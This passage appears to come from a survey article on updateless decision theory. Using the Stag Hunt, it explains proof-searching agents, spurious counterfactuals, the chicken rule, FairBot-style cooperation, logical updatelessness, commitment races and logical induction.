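Slepnev credited the basic idea of his agent to Vladimir Nesov and himself. The agent has access to its own source code and the world's, and it uses a halting oracle to check which statements have proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Like the proof-searching agents in the button games, it finds provable statements of the form "if I take this act, the payoff is u" and takes the act with the highest u. Against an exact copy of herself, Alice can prove that she gets 4 if she hunts stag and 3 if she hunts hare.

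In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. So if Alice can prove that she won't hunt stag, she can also prove that hunting stag would pay 0, or a million. Such statements are called spurious counterfactuals. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses a choice between 5 and 10 to show how they can make an agent choose the worse act. The same argument works for a hunter with a copy. Suppose the first proof Alice looks for about Stag is that it pays 0, the first she looks for about Hare is that it pays 3, and she knows this search order.

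1. Suppose there is a proof that she hunts hare.
2. There is then a proof that she doesn't hunt stag, and so a proof that if she hunts stag, she gets 0.
3. She finds that proof before the sensible one, compares 0 with 3, and hunts hare.

Peano arithmetic can reproduce these steps, so it proves that if there is a proof that she hunts hare, then she hunts hare. By Löb's theorem, any such system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. So Peano arithmetic proves that she hunts hare, and she does, although her copy would have hunted stag with her.

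Nesov's remedy is known as playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for a proof that it will not take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. Taking the act would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists if the formal system proves only truths. This also eliminates spurious counterfactuals. If the system proved both that Stag yields 0 and that Stag yields 4, it would also prove that Alice doesn't hunt stag, and she would then hunt it immediately.

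Benson-Tilsen proves that, for one simple class of agents that know their search order, the only orders that guarantee the best outcome are those in which the agent first searches, for every act, for a proof that it yields the highest possible payoff. In the Stag Hunt, Alice would look for proofs that Stag yields 4 and that Hare yields 4 before considering any other payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities, because taking any act that has probability zero might only force that act's probability to be infinitesimal. Like exploration, the rule keeps the agent from being certain about its act too early, but it never makes the agent act at random.

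By searching for proofs, the agent can recognise some partners that the mask misses. A reply under Slepnev's post pointed out that the agent has to find its copies in the world for itself. If it can prove that a rewritten world program is equivalent to the original, it does just as well in the rewritten one, so an unused line in Bob's code would make no difference.

A partner who uses a really different algorithm is harder for Alice to handle. She may find no provable payoff for Stag, in which case Slepnev's agent gives up. A commenter suggested assigning 0 to any act without a provable payoff. In the Stag Hunt, Alice can always prove that Hare yields 3, so under this rule she would hunt hare with every partner whose behaviour she couldn't prove. Slepnev agreed that the change would work but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal, since such cases often arise in games where the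 players' positions differ.

### Partners who look for proofs about each other

Two programs can cooperate without being copies if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) start from an older program they call CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots with trivially different code defect against each other, much as the masked agents failed to recognise each other. A second program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

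Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect them to search forever or defect. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. The FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different formal systems if these share enough logic. FairBot also never cooperates with a defector, provided that its formal system proves only truths.

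FairBot's counterpart in the Stag Hunt hunts stag if she can prove that her partner will, and otherwise hunts hare, so she always gets at least 3. Barasz and colleagues objected that FairBot wastes utility in the Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating with a program that always cooperates, and they designed PrudentBot to avoid this. The hunter doesn't have this fault, because hunting stag is her best reply to a partner who always does.

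The result depends on which act the programs try to prove. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explained to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, and that two such programs both take whichever act they try to prove. We call a hunter who follows the rule above a stag-prover. A hare-prover hunts hare if he can prove that his partner will, and otherwise hunts stag.

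| Alice | Bob | Acts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag-prover | Stag-prover | Stag, Stag | 4, 4 |
| Hare-prover | Hare-prover | Hare, Hare | 3, 3 |
| Stag-prover | Hare-prover | Hare, Stag | 3, 0 |
| Stag-prover | Always hunts hare | Hare, Hare | 3, 3 |
| Stag-prover | Always hunts stag | Stag, Stag | 4, 4 |

In the mixed pair, each agent does the opposite of what its rule seems designed to do. To hunt stag, Alice would need a proof that Bob finds no proof that she hunts hare. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that some statement has no proof would amount to proving the system consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so Alice finds no proof and hunts hare. Bob finds no proof for the same reason, and hunts stag alone.

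Löb's theorem thus determines how each matching pair behaves, whereas a reflective oracle would allow three equilibria. But which equilibrium the programs reach depends on which act the programmers have them try to prove. Barasz and colleagues leave open how such programs should handle games with more than one good equilibrium.

According to Oesterheld, a 2019 paper by Andrew Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem still supports cooperation when each of these programs checks only proofs up to some length. The two lengths can differ if both are long enough.

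### When two programs make the same decision

A criterion for when two programs count as making the same decision would settle much of the disagreement about updateless counterfactuals. Alice would then know whether to treat Bob as a copy of herself or as a separate player.

The mask's criterion, that two programs make the same oracle call, is too narrow, but requiring only that they give the same output would be too broad. If Alice in fact hunts hare, her program gives the same output as one that always hunts hare. If she supposed that both outputs would change together, she would hunt stag while the other program still hunted hare. The chicken rule prevents this mistake for an agent that searches for proofs, because such an agent can't prove what it will do and so can't prove that a constant program will match it.

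Barasz and colleagues define a criterion between these two, by which programs are behaviourally equivalent if Peano arithmetic proves that they act alike towards every possible opponent. FairBot is not equivalent to a program that always cooperates, even though both cooperate with FairBot, and harmless changes to FairBot's code don't matter. But two CliqueBots that differ by a single space are not equivalent, because each cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against copies of the other. Filan raised a similar problem with Oesterheld. One program cooperates if its opponent is identical to it and otherwise defects, and another defects if its opponent is different and otherwise cooperates. They express the same rule, but they behave differently towards each other's copies.

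According to Oesterheld, researchers mostly agree that results should depend on what programs do and not on how they are written, but he doesn't think this condition is enough. The robustness they want from such programs is still intuitive and has no formal definition. It is also unclear how much two programs may differ in behaviour, for instance whether a partner who cooperates 95 percent of the time should count as a cooperator.

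The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. In discussing functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, he asks why an agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This involves no contradiction, because other possible agents do choose A. Alice could then consider hunting stag without a masked oracle or a spurious proof. But she would still need to know whether Bob is that kind of agent too, and the supposition doesn't specify this.

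## Whether an agent should update on logical facts

Alice could work through Bob's code until she knows what it returns, instead of asking what kind of agent he is. If it returns Hare, hunting stag will get her nothing, so hunting hare seems like the only sensible reply. A logically updateless agent might hunt stag anyway, because it follows the policy that looked best before the calculation. Following that policy can give Alice a higher average payoff if Bob's choice depends on how she would respond to each possible output.

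### A partner who checks her reply

Suppose that Alice has Bob's source code and derives what it returns before she moves. Bob's program first computes a digit of pi that nobody has worked out yet. If the digit is 0, Bob is stubborn and hunts hare. Otherwise he is demanding, which means he checks what Alice's program would do on deriving "Hare" and hunts stag exactly if she would hunt stag. Let h be the probability Alice assigns to Bob being stubborn before she does the calculation. Only one of the ten possible digits makes him stubborn, so h is 0.1.

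Alice has four policies that involve no randomising.

| Alice's policy | Payoff if Bob is stubborn | Payoff if Bob is demanding | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to what she derives | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always Hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always Stag | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − h) |
| The opposite of what she derives | 0 | 3 | 3(1 − h) |

If she plays a best response, a demanding Bob finds that she would answer "Hare" with Hare, so they both hunt hare and she gets 3. If she always hunts stag, a demanding Bob joins her. Her expected payoff is then 4(1 − h), where h is the probability that Bob is stubborn, so always hunting stag is better when h < 1/4. At h = 0.1, it is worth 3.6. If the digits 1 and 2 also made Bob stubborn, h would be 0.3 and it would be worth only 2.8.

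Suppose that Alice chose to always hunt stag when h was 0.1, and that she then derives "Hare". She knows that the digit is 0, that stag will give her nothing and that hare would give her 3. Logical updatelessness still requires her to hunt stag. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could not have been different, so she gives up 3 for the sake of a case that is mathematically impossible. One defence is that she may meet many partners whose programs use different digits, and her policy averages 3.6 over all of them.

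The example depends on a partner who acts against his own interests. When Alice plays a best response, a demanding Bob gets 3, but he could have had 4 by hunting stag, because she would have derived "Stag" and joined him. A sensible Bob chooses the action with the highest payoff for him given Alice's policy, so he hunts stag whether she plays a best response or always hunts stag. Suppose that Bob is stubborn with probability h, demanding with probability g, and otherwise sensible. Compared with playing a best response, always hunting stag gains Alice 1 with a demanding partner, loses her 3 with a stubborn one and makes no difference with a sensible one, so it is better only if g > 3h.

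### Why a reflective oracle does not model the problem

A reflective oracle can't represent Alice's position before she does the calculation. It answers questions about programs at once, so she is never unsure what Bob's program returns. With an oracle, h is either 0 or 1 from the start, and the prior matters only for values in between. If h is 0, she should be ready to hunt stag whatever she derives, and if h is 1, she should hunt hare.

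Reflective oracles involve probabilities, but these don't express uncertainty about logical facts. When the oracle randomises about the liar program, the probability of 1/2 is how often the program returns 1. The Bayesian players who use an oracle have priors over which program their partner runs, but once they know the program, the oracle determines what it does. It wouldn't help Alice to wait until she has chosen a policy before using her oracle, because she would need a probability for each answer it might give, and the oracle contains only the answers.

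Taylor's theorem that every globally optimal policy is also locally optimal doesn't cover such cases either. Her model specifies the probability of each next state as part of the problem. She wrote at the end of *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* that it was unclear how to extend the analysis to "non-Cartesian environments where logical updatelessness is important".

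In more recent work with reflective oracles, Wyeth deliberately sets the question aside. His *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) asks how an agent with unlimited computing power should act if it is part of the world it reasons about. The agent's prior covers its own acts as well as its observations, so it starts out unsure which program it is running. Wyeth supposes that if it read its own source code, it would become certain of its future decisions. It could still evaluate acts it was sure not to take, because its prior gives every finite history a positive probability. He leaves open what happens as those probabilities approach zero.

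Wyeth also worries that the project could become a "theory of nothing", since any agent in a universe with limited computation has limits too. His main theorem was meant to show that such an agent acts almost optimally if it is almost certain it will carry out its own policy. He later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't normally take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

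### The case for keeping to the earlier policy

Logical updatelessness was part of UDT from the beginning. In Wei Dai's first version, the "mathematical intuition subroutine" assigns probabilities to the ways other programs could run. McAllister defines these as the histories a program might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". They can include mathematically impossible histories that the agent can't yet rule out. The agent then chooses among outputs by their value under these probabilities, with no separate rule for logical facts.

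One reason to treat the two kinds of fact alike is that an agent can often learn the same thing by calculation or by observation. Alice could find out what Bob's program returns by doing the calculation herself or by looking at his screen. If she were updateless about the screen but not about the calculation, her choice would depend on how she happened to find out.

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging gives a more direct argument. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009. In one version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just costs you $100, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so you would gladly commit to it.

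The predictor can replace the coin with the parity of the trillionth digit of pi. If you haven't computed the digit and have no reason to think the predictor picked it to trick you, the calculation is the same, and you would still want to bind yourself before learning the answer. The same substitution works in Demski and Garrabrant's card game. If Alice's private card is a digit that she computes, and she updates on it, she still pays 50 cents on average, when she could have paid 25.

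Some decision theorists regard this wish to bind oneself as a sign that the theory is defective. Demski says in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. A theory that does not recommend switching is said to tile, because an agent that follows it would build successors that follow it too.

Philosophers have a rival standard of consistency, never breaking one's own plans. A commenter under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* pointed out that a sophisticated chooser, who plans by predicting what she will later want, meets this standard even though she refuses to pay the mugger. Wei Dai replied that such a chooser would still rewrite herself, if she could, into an agent that pays. But Demski writes in *In defense of open minded UDT* that he knows of no tiling theorem for UDT, so it is only a conjecture that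 an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged.

A commenter there gave a reason to doubt the conjecture. A decision made now and a decision made much later may be evidence about different things. For example, the choices of a person programming an AI system are probably most similar to other people's choices, while the system's later choices may be most similar to those of other advanced systems. The person could then have reason not to let the system act on its own correlations. Demski answered that a tiling theorem would need to exclude such cases by assuming that outcomes depend on an agent's policy and not on the reasoning that produced it.

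### The agent that simulates its predictor

The standard test case for logical updatelessness is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. As before, the closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the visible $1,000. The predictor can do only some short, general reasoning about the agent, but that reasoning is accurate. The agent can run the predictor's whole program before it chooses.

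An agent that simulates the predictor and updates on the result knows whether the closed box is full. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so it takes both. The predictor can work this out without simulating the agent in detail, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that decides beforehand to take one box, whatever the simulation shows, gets $1,000,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor might also have got $1,000,000, just by reasoning that its choice and the prediction would match.

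This case is stronger than the one about the demanding hunter, because the predictor has no strange motive and loses nothing by predicting correctly. According to a commenter under *In defense of open minded UDT*, such problems call for a decision procedure that deliberately leaves out certain information, whether or not the agent as a whole has it. Someone then has to specify which information to leave out, which makes the case harder for UDT than it looks.

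### The cost of a bad prior

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024), Martín Soto argues that no general rule can settle whether an agent should update on logical facts. He was answering the claim that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict simply by being updateless. In his view, for every fact an agent might learn, it has to trade the benefits of learning that fact against the benefits of keeping its policy fixed.

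A digit of pi that would spoil a counterfactual mugging might be useful for something else. If the agent knew exactly when it would need the digit, it could compute it on those occasions and then forget it, but usually it doesn't know. Learning everything and then deciding which facts to use doesn't solve this problem. Soto points out that if the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has already updated. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent is being updateless.

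The choice therefore depends on the prior, and two reasonable priors can lead to opposite choices. Alice should always hunt stag if h is 0.1, but she should play a best response if h is 0.3. Someone who had thought about pi for only a few seconds might not even know that its ten digits seem equally common.

Wyeth makes the same objection in a 2025 post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. An ordinary Bayesian with a reasonable prior can usually recover from a mistaken belief as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent might follow a foolish policy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth also found that the theory's supporters don't agree on how far back the prior should go. On the most extreme view, the agent should keep the commitments it would have made before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe.

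### Races to commit

The prior is most dangerous when agents have a reason to act on it quickly. Soto uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and then gives the best response, never crashes. But if the other driver knows this, he can drive straight and win. The first driver would do better to commit to driving straight before the other does.

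A driver can learn about the other driver by thinking about what he is likely to do, as well as by watching him. If she concludes that he won't swerve, she will want to swerve herself, so she may commit to driving straight before thinking about him at all. If both drivers do this, each expecting the other to give in, they crash. Researchers call this a commitment race. A commenter pointed out that if you swerve for opponents who have committed to driving straight, others will make the same commitment to exploit you, but if you never swerve, you are one of those opponents yourself.

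In the Stag Hunt, a race to commit is less harmful. If Alice and Bob both rush to commit to Stag, each gets 4. Neither can gain by scaring the other into a worse choice, and a hunter who sees the other commit to Stag does best by choosing Stag too. The risk is that a hunter commits based on a poor early guess. If Alice initially gives Bob a 0.7 probability of hunting stag and treats his choice as independent of her policy, she commits to Hare, even though a little more thought might have raised her estimate above 3/4.

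Soto also considers which kind of agent would last longer. He compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. Such gamblers tend to go broke sooner than those who limit their stakes. But agents that always update may lose their resources to others who exploit them, and he doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

### Replies to Soto

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to this argument by saying that learning means reacting to news as one's earlier self would have wanted. On his account, an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. An example from the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT* supports him. One envelope holds $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and only a long calculation can show which is which. Choosing at random loses $4,950 on average and refusing both gains nothing, so the best policy, judged from the prior, is to do the calculation and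 open the envelope with $100.

Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for an agent that punishes others for learning something even though this lowers its own payoff. The demanding hunter is close to such an agent, because he gives up 1 unit of payoff to withhold the stag from a partner who would act on her derivation. So in the Stag Hunt, most of the case for logical updatelessness depends on how common demanding hunters are.

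Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn. He said his argument was about whether the agent's acts should depend on what it learns, which the agent has to decide in advance. Agents with different priors will decide this differently and may then fail to coordinate. He had seen no convincing argument that most highly capable agents would end up with compatible priors.

Another commenter proposed that an agent update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so a commitment race can't stop it from reasoning further. It still does well in the usual Newcomb problems, where the agent can't compute the prediction. If a mugger used a digit of pi, the agent would refuse to pay once it knew the digit, and so would miss some possible gains. The commenter accepted this but thought such cases would be rare. If one came up, the agent could bind itself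 in some other way, perhaps by building another agent.

Under this rule, Alice plays a best response to whatever she derives. She gets 3 from stubborn and demanding partners and 4 from sensible ones, which is the best she can do unless demanding partners outnumber stubborn ones by more than three to one. Soto objected that other agents may not follow the same rule, since some might expect to gain by breaking it. He added that the agent would have to choose any outside commitment before it had thought much, so the commitment could be bad.

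Other commenters suggested ways to make commitment races less damaging. In Chicken, the drivers could first look for a fair arrangement, such as a coin toss to decide who swerves. If one driver has already committed to going straight, the other could also go straight often enough to make that commitment a losing one. Soto replied that each side might have its own idea of fairness and punish the other for departing from it. One commenter said that commitments help only when others can predict them better than chance, and that an agent can make itself unpredictable by acting at random. Acting at random might help against a mugger or a reckless driver, but a stag hunter gains nothing from being hard to predict.

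### Updating late

One compromise is to be updateless for a while and then update. Demski argues for something like this with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Every week the predictor asks for $100 because of the same coin toss, and if the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 a week. The calculation is the same each time, so UDT pays forever. Demski expects many readers to be happy to pay at first but to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the coin is a digit of pi. A commenter replied that fifty years of payments is just one mugging with higher stakes, and Demski accepted that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition.

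He thinks another example is more convincing. Suppose an agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents that would update if they lived on Earth. The agent then finds that it lives on Earth. An ordinary Bayesian can now ignore Lizard World, but a UDT agent still takes it into account.

We can put Alice in this position. With h at 0.1, always hunting stag is worth 0.6 more on Earth than playing a best response. If the lizards' reward is worth more than 0.6 to her, she plays a best response on Earth, and no amount of evidence against the lizards' existence will change that. If her prior gives Lizard World only 1 percent, a reward above 59.4 has the same effect.

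Demski argues that a prior broad enough to learn from will contain a lot of nonsense of this kind. One objection was that for every world that rewards a policy, another may punish it, so the effects cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Another objection was that ordinary Bayesians have a similar weakness, since they might avoid apples all their lives in case a god rewards them for it after death. Demski agreed, but thought that UDT had both this problem and the lizard problem.

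His suggested remedy, which he calls Eventual Learning, is to let the agent's prior lag behind its knowledge. At time t, the agent uses UDT with the beliefs it would have had by updating on everything up to an earlier time f(t). Because f(t) grows without limit, the prior eventually includes each fact the agent learns.

Suppose that Alice hunts every day with the same Bob, whose digit never changes, and that a demanding Bob looks only at what she would do that day. She always hunts stag for T days, and after that plays a best response. Compared with playing a best response throughout, she gains 1 a day for T days if he is demanding and loses 3 a day if he is stubborn. Her expected gain is

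T(1 − 4h),

which is 60 when T is 100 and h is 0.1. If Bob turns out to be stubborn, she loses 300 and no more, while an agent that never updated would go on losing 3 a day.

*In defense of open minded UDT* uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, and does not present it as a requirement of rationality. In the comments, Soto objected that Eventual Learning doesn't remove the trade-off, because on any given day the agent must still choose between the benefit of updating on what it knows and the benefit of sticking to its policy. Demski answered that an agent that meets the same problem many times can get some of both benefits.

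Wyeth prefers to start from evidential decision theory (EDT) and let the agent adopt policies over time, using everything it knows when it adopts them. Researchers call the result Son of EDT. If Alice hears about Bob before she computes the digit, she can commit to hunting stag at h = 0.1, as an updateless agent would, but if she already knows the digit, she uses it. The agent handles the Newcomb-like problems it foresees, and it does not have to honour commitments from a time when it knew less. Wyeth concedes that if the agent can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it may lock in bad policies just as UDT does. He also grants that the theory isn't clean, because an evidential agent may modify itself many times, with no simple description of the result.

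### Probabilities from logical induction

All of these proposals need something to supply h. Logical induction is the best-developed method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and efficient computer programs called traders buy and sell shares every day. *Logical induction incomplete* explains that a theorem prover works alongside the market. Statements it has proved get probability 1, statements it has refuted get 0, and the rest get their market price.

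The traditional test for probabilities is that nobody can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to make you lose. Passing this test requires knowing every logical truth. *Logical Induction* weakens the test by treating probabilities as market prices and requiring only that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, suppose the market kept charging 0.3 for shares that each pay 1 if some distant digit of pi is 0. A trader could sell one share for each digit. If about a tenth of the digits turned out to be 0, the trader would make 0.2 per share on average, and its profits would grow without limit. So the price has to settle near 0.1 unless someone finds a quick way to predict the digits.

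Such a market has many of the properties we would want in a reasoner with limited time. Its beliefs are consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Unlike the reflective oracle, it also lets Alice have h near 0.1 before the calculation and h equal to 0 or 1 after it.

Even so, logical induction has not produced an updateless theory that researchers accept. Its guarantee concerns the long run. A trader can make only a limited profit in a limited number of days, so the criterion allows the prices on any particular day to be badly wrong. On the day Alice fixes her policy, one market might put h at 0.1 and another at 0.3, and both could meet the criterion.

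She would also have to choose which day's prices to use. Very early prices may not yet reflect that a demanding Bob responds to her policy, but if she waits too long, they will already reflect the digit. The agent that simulates its predictor has the same difficulty, because it needs beliefs accurate enough to show that the prediction depends on its policy but not so accurate that they include the prediction. Soto and Demski built a framework for updateless choice on logical inductors, and Soto reports that exactly what to update on remained a "free parameter".

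Counterfactuals are also a problem here, because to compare policies, Alice needs to know what would follow from acts she is almost sure she won't take. Bets that depend on such acts rarely pay out, so traders have little opportunity to correct the prices.

Computing time is another obstacle. According to Wyeth, the best current proposals for UDT are supposed to outperform every polynomial-time method, but take exponential time to run. He expects a proper version to require much of computational complexity theory.

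### Restricting the possible worlds

The *UDT1.01* series, by Appel (who posts as Diffractor), takes a different approach to the prior. For any policy, one can describe a world where agents that would follow that policy in every conceivable situation get a good outcome and all others get a terrible one. No method of choosing policies can do well in all of these worlds. Appel blames this problem for the slow progress on UDT and says that uncertainty about mathematics makes the problem far worse.

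The Stag Hunt has a small version of this problem. Suppose Bob is contrary and hunts stag if and only if Alice would hunt hare after deriving "Hare". If she plays a best response, he hunts stag and they get 4 each, but if she always hunts stag, he hunts hare and she gets nothing. If demanding and contrary partners are equally likely, playing a best response is better, because always hunting stag gains her 1 with a demanding partner and loses her 4 with a contrary one. So the advantage of ignoring a derivation depends on which odd partners the prior includes.

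Appel proposes to borrow from learning theory, which asks whether a single strategy can eventually do well in every world of a given set. If the set is too rich, no strategy can. For example, learning an arbitrary yes-or-no property of 20-bit strings requires seeing nearly all 1,048,576 of them, but far fewer are enough if the property has a simple form. Similarly, an updateless agent might succeed in a restricted set of worlds where it can find out which other agents exist, how well they predict it and which commitments they reward.

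The restriction would determine much of what UDT normally leaves to the prior. Soto describes some of Appel's unpublished results as promising because they suggest that good updateless policies may not be very hard to compute. But the results depend on the assumption that the world contains few facts that an agent would be better off not learning. Appel planned ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but the index of *UDT1.01* lists five.
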